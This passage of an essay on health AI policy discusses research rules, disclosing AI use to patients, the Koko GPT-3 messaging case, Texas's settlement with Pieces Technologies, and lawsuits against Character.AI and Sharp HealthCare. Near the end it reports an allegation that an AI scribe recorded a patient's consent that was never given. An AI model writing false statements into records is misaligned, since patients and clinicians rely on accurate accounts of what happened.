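These rules discourage hospitals from studying the tools they adopt. A hospital that installs a tool everywhere and measures nothing has the least paperwork, although it exposes the most patients and learns the least. Ethics committees can reduce the problem by waiving consent for a study that poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and does not harm patients' rights or welfare. A comparison of two note-writing tools might qualify, but a test of software that tells people with chest pain whether to stay at home almost certainly would not.

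### Whether patients should know

A hospital that is trying out an unproven tool should tell its patients, whether or not the law defines this as research. Those patients take a risk partly for the benefit of the company and of future patients. People are entitled to decide which risks they take for the benefit of others, and they can't decide about a risk that nobody has mentioned.

Disclosure could also help patients catch errors. If the woman in the example had known that software drafted her instructions, she might have asked her pharmacist about the second blood thinner. Dan Noyes, the patient who told the FDA that approval was not the finish line, also asked for disclosure of how AI tools affect care decisions, according to Healthcare Dive.

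The Joint Commission guidance supports telling patients, when appropriate, if AI directly affects their care, and getting their consent when relevant. Cohen calls this a strong position, since many scholars don't think hospitals should always disclose medical AI, let alone always ask permission. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires healthcare providers who use AI in a patient's care to tell the patient.

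One objection is that hospitals use a lot of software without asking patients. Patients who are notified about every program will stop reading the notices and may miss the one that matters. Asking for consent can also fail to give patients a real choice. A patient at the only hospital in a rural county can't go elsewhere, and the hospital may be unable to switch a tool off for one person. If many patients refuse, those who remain may be younger or healthier, which makes the results harder to apply to everyone else.

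Disclosure can also change the effect of a product. In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced that it had used GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Morris said recipients rated these messages higher than ones people had written alone, but that the messages stopped working once recipients learned a machine had helped. Critics objected that Koko had not obtained ethics review or informed consent. If the benefit disappears when people know a machine helped, the test measured a benefit that a product that disclosed its use of AI could not deliver, so this case supports disclosure more than it undermines it.

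The objections about fatigue and choice are stronger, but they mainly affect how hospitals should tell patients about a tool. A short notice seems enough for an AI scribe whose notes a doctor corrects. When a tool acts without a clinician's approval, or its errors could do lasting harm, the hospital should ask for explicit consent and offer ordinary care to anyone who refuses. A signed consent form should not excuse carelessness by the hospital, because it would then become another way to make patients bear the loss from errors.

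### Enforcement after the fact

Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies in 2024 showed that a state can act against a health AI company without a new AI law or an injured patient. The attorney general used the state's ordinary law against deceptive trade practices. For five years, the company must explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, and must tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows of or reasonably should know of.

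A state can use this approach for products outside device law and before anyone is hurt, but it depends on what the company has claimed. A vendor that publishes no error rate gives the attorney general much less to investigate, although its customers know even less about its product. Pieces paid no money, so the main deterrents were the publicity and the cost of the investigation.

Private lawsuits have since tested other grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself proceed with claims that the companion chatbot Character.AI was a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling still matters for people who ask a chatbot about their health at home, because they have no doctor or hospital to sue.

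In another case, a lawsuit filed in November 2025, a patient accused Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, of using an AI scribe to record his appointment without his consent. He also alleges that his medical record said he had consented. If both claims are true, the tool added a false statement to his record.

Lawsuits can make companies more careful only if injured people find out what injured them. If nobody told the woman with two blood thinners that an LLM had drafted her instructions, her lawyer might sue the doctor and never ask about the software.
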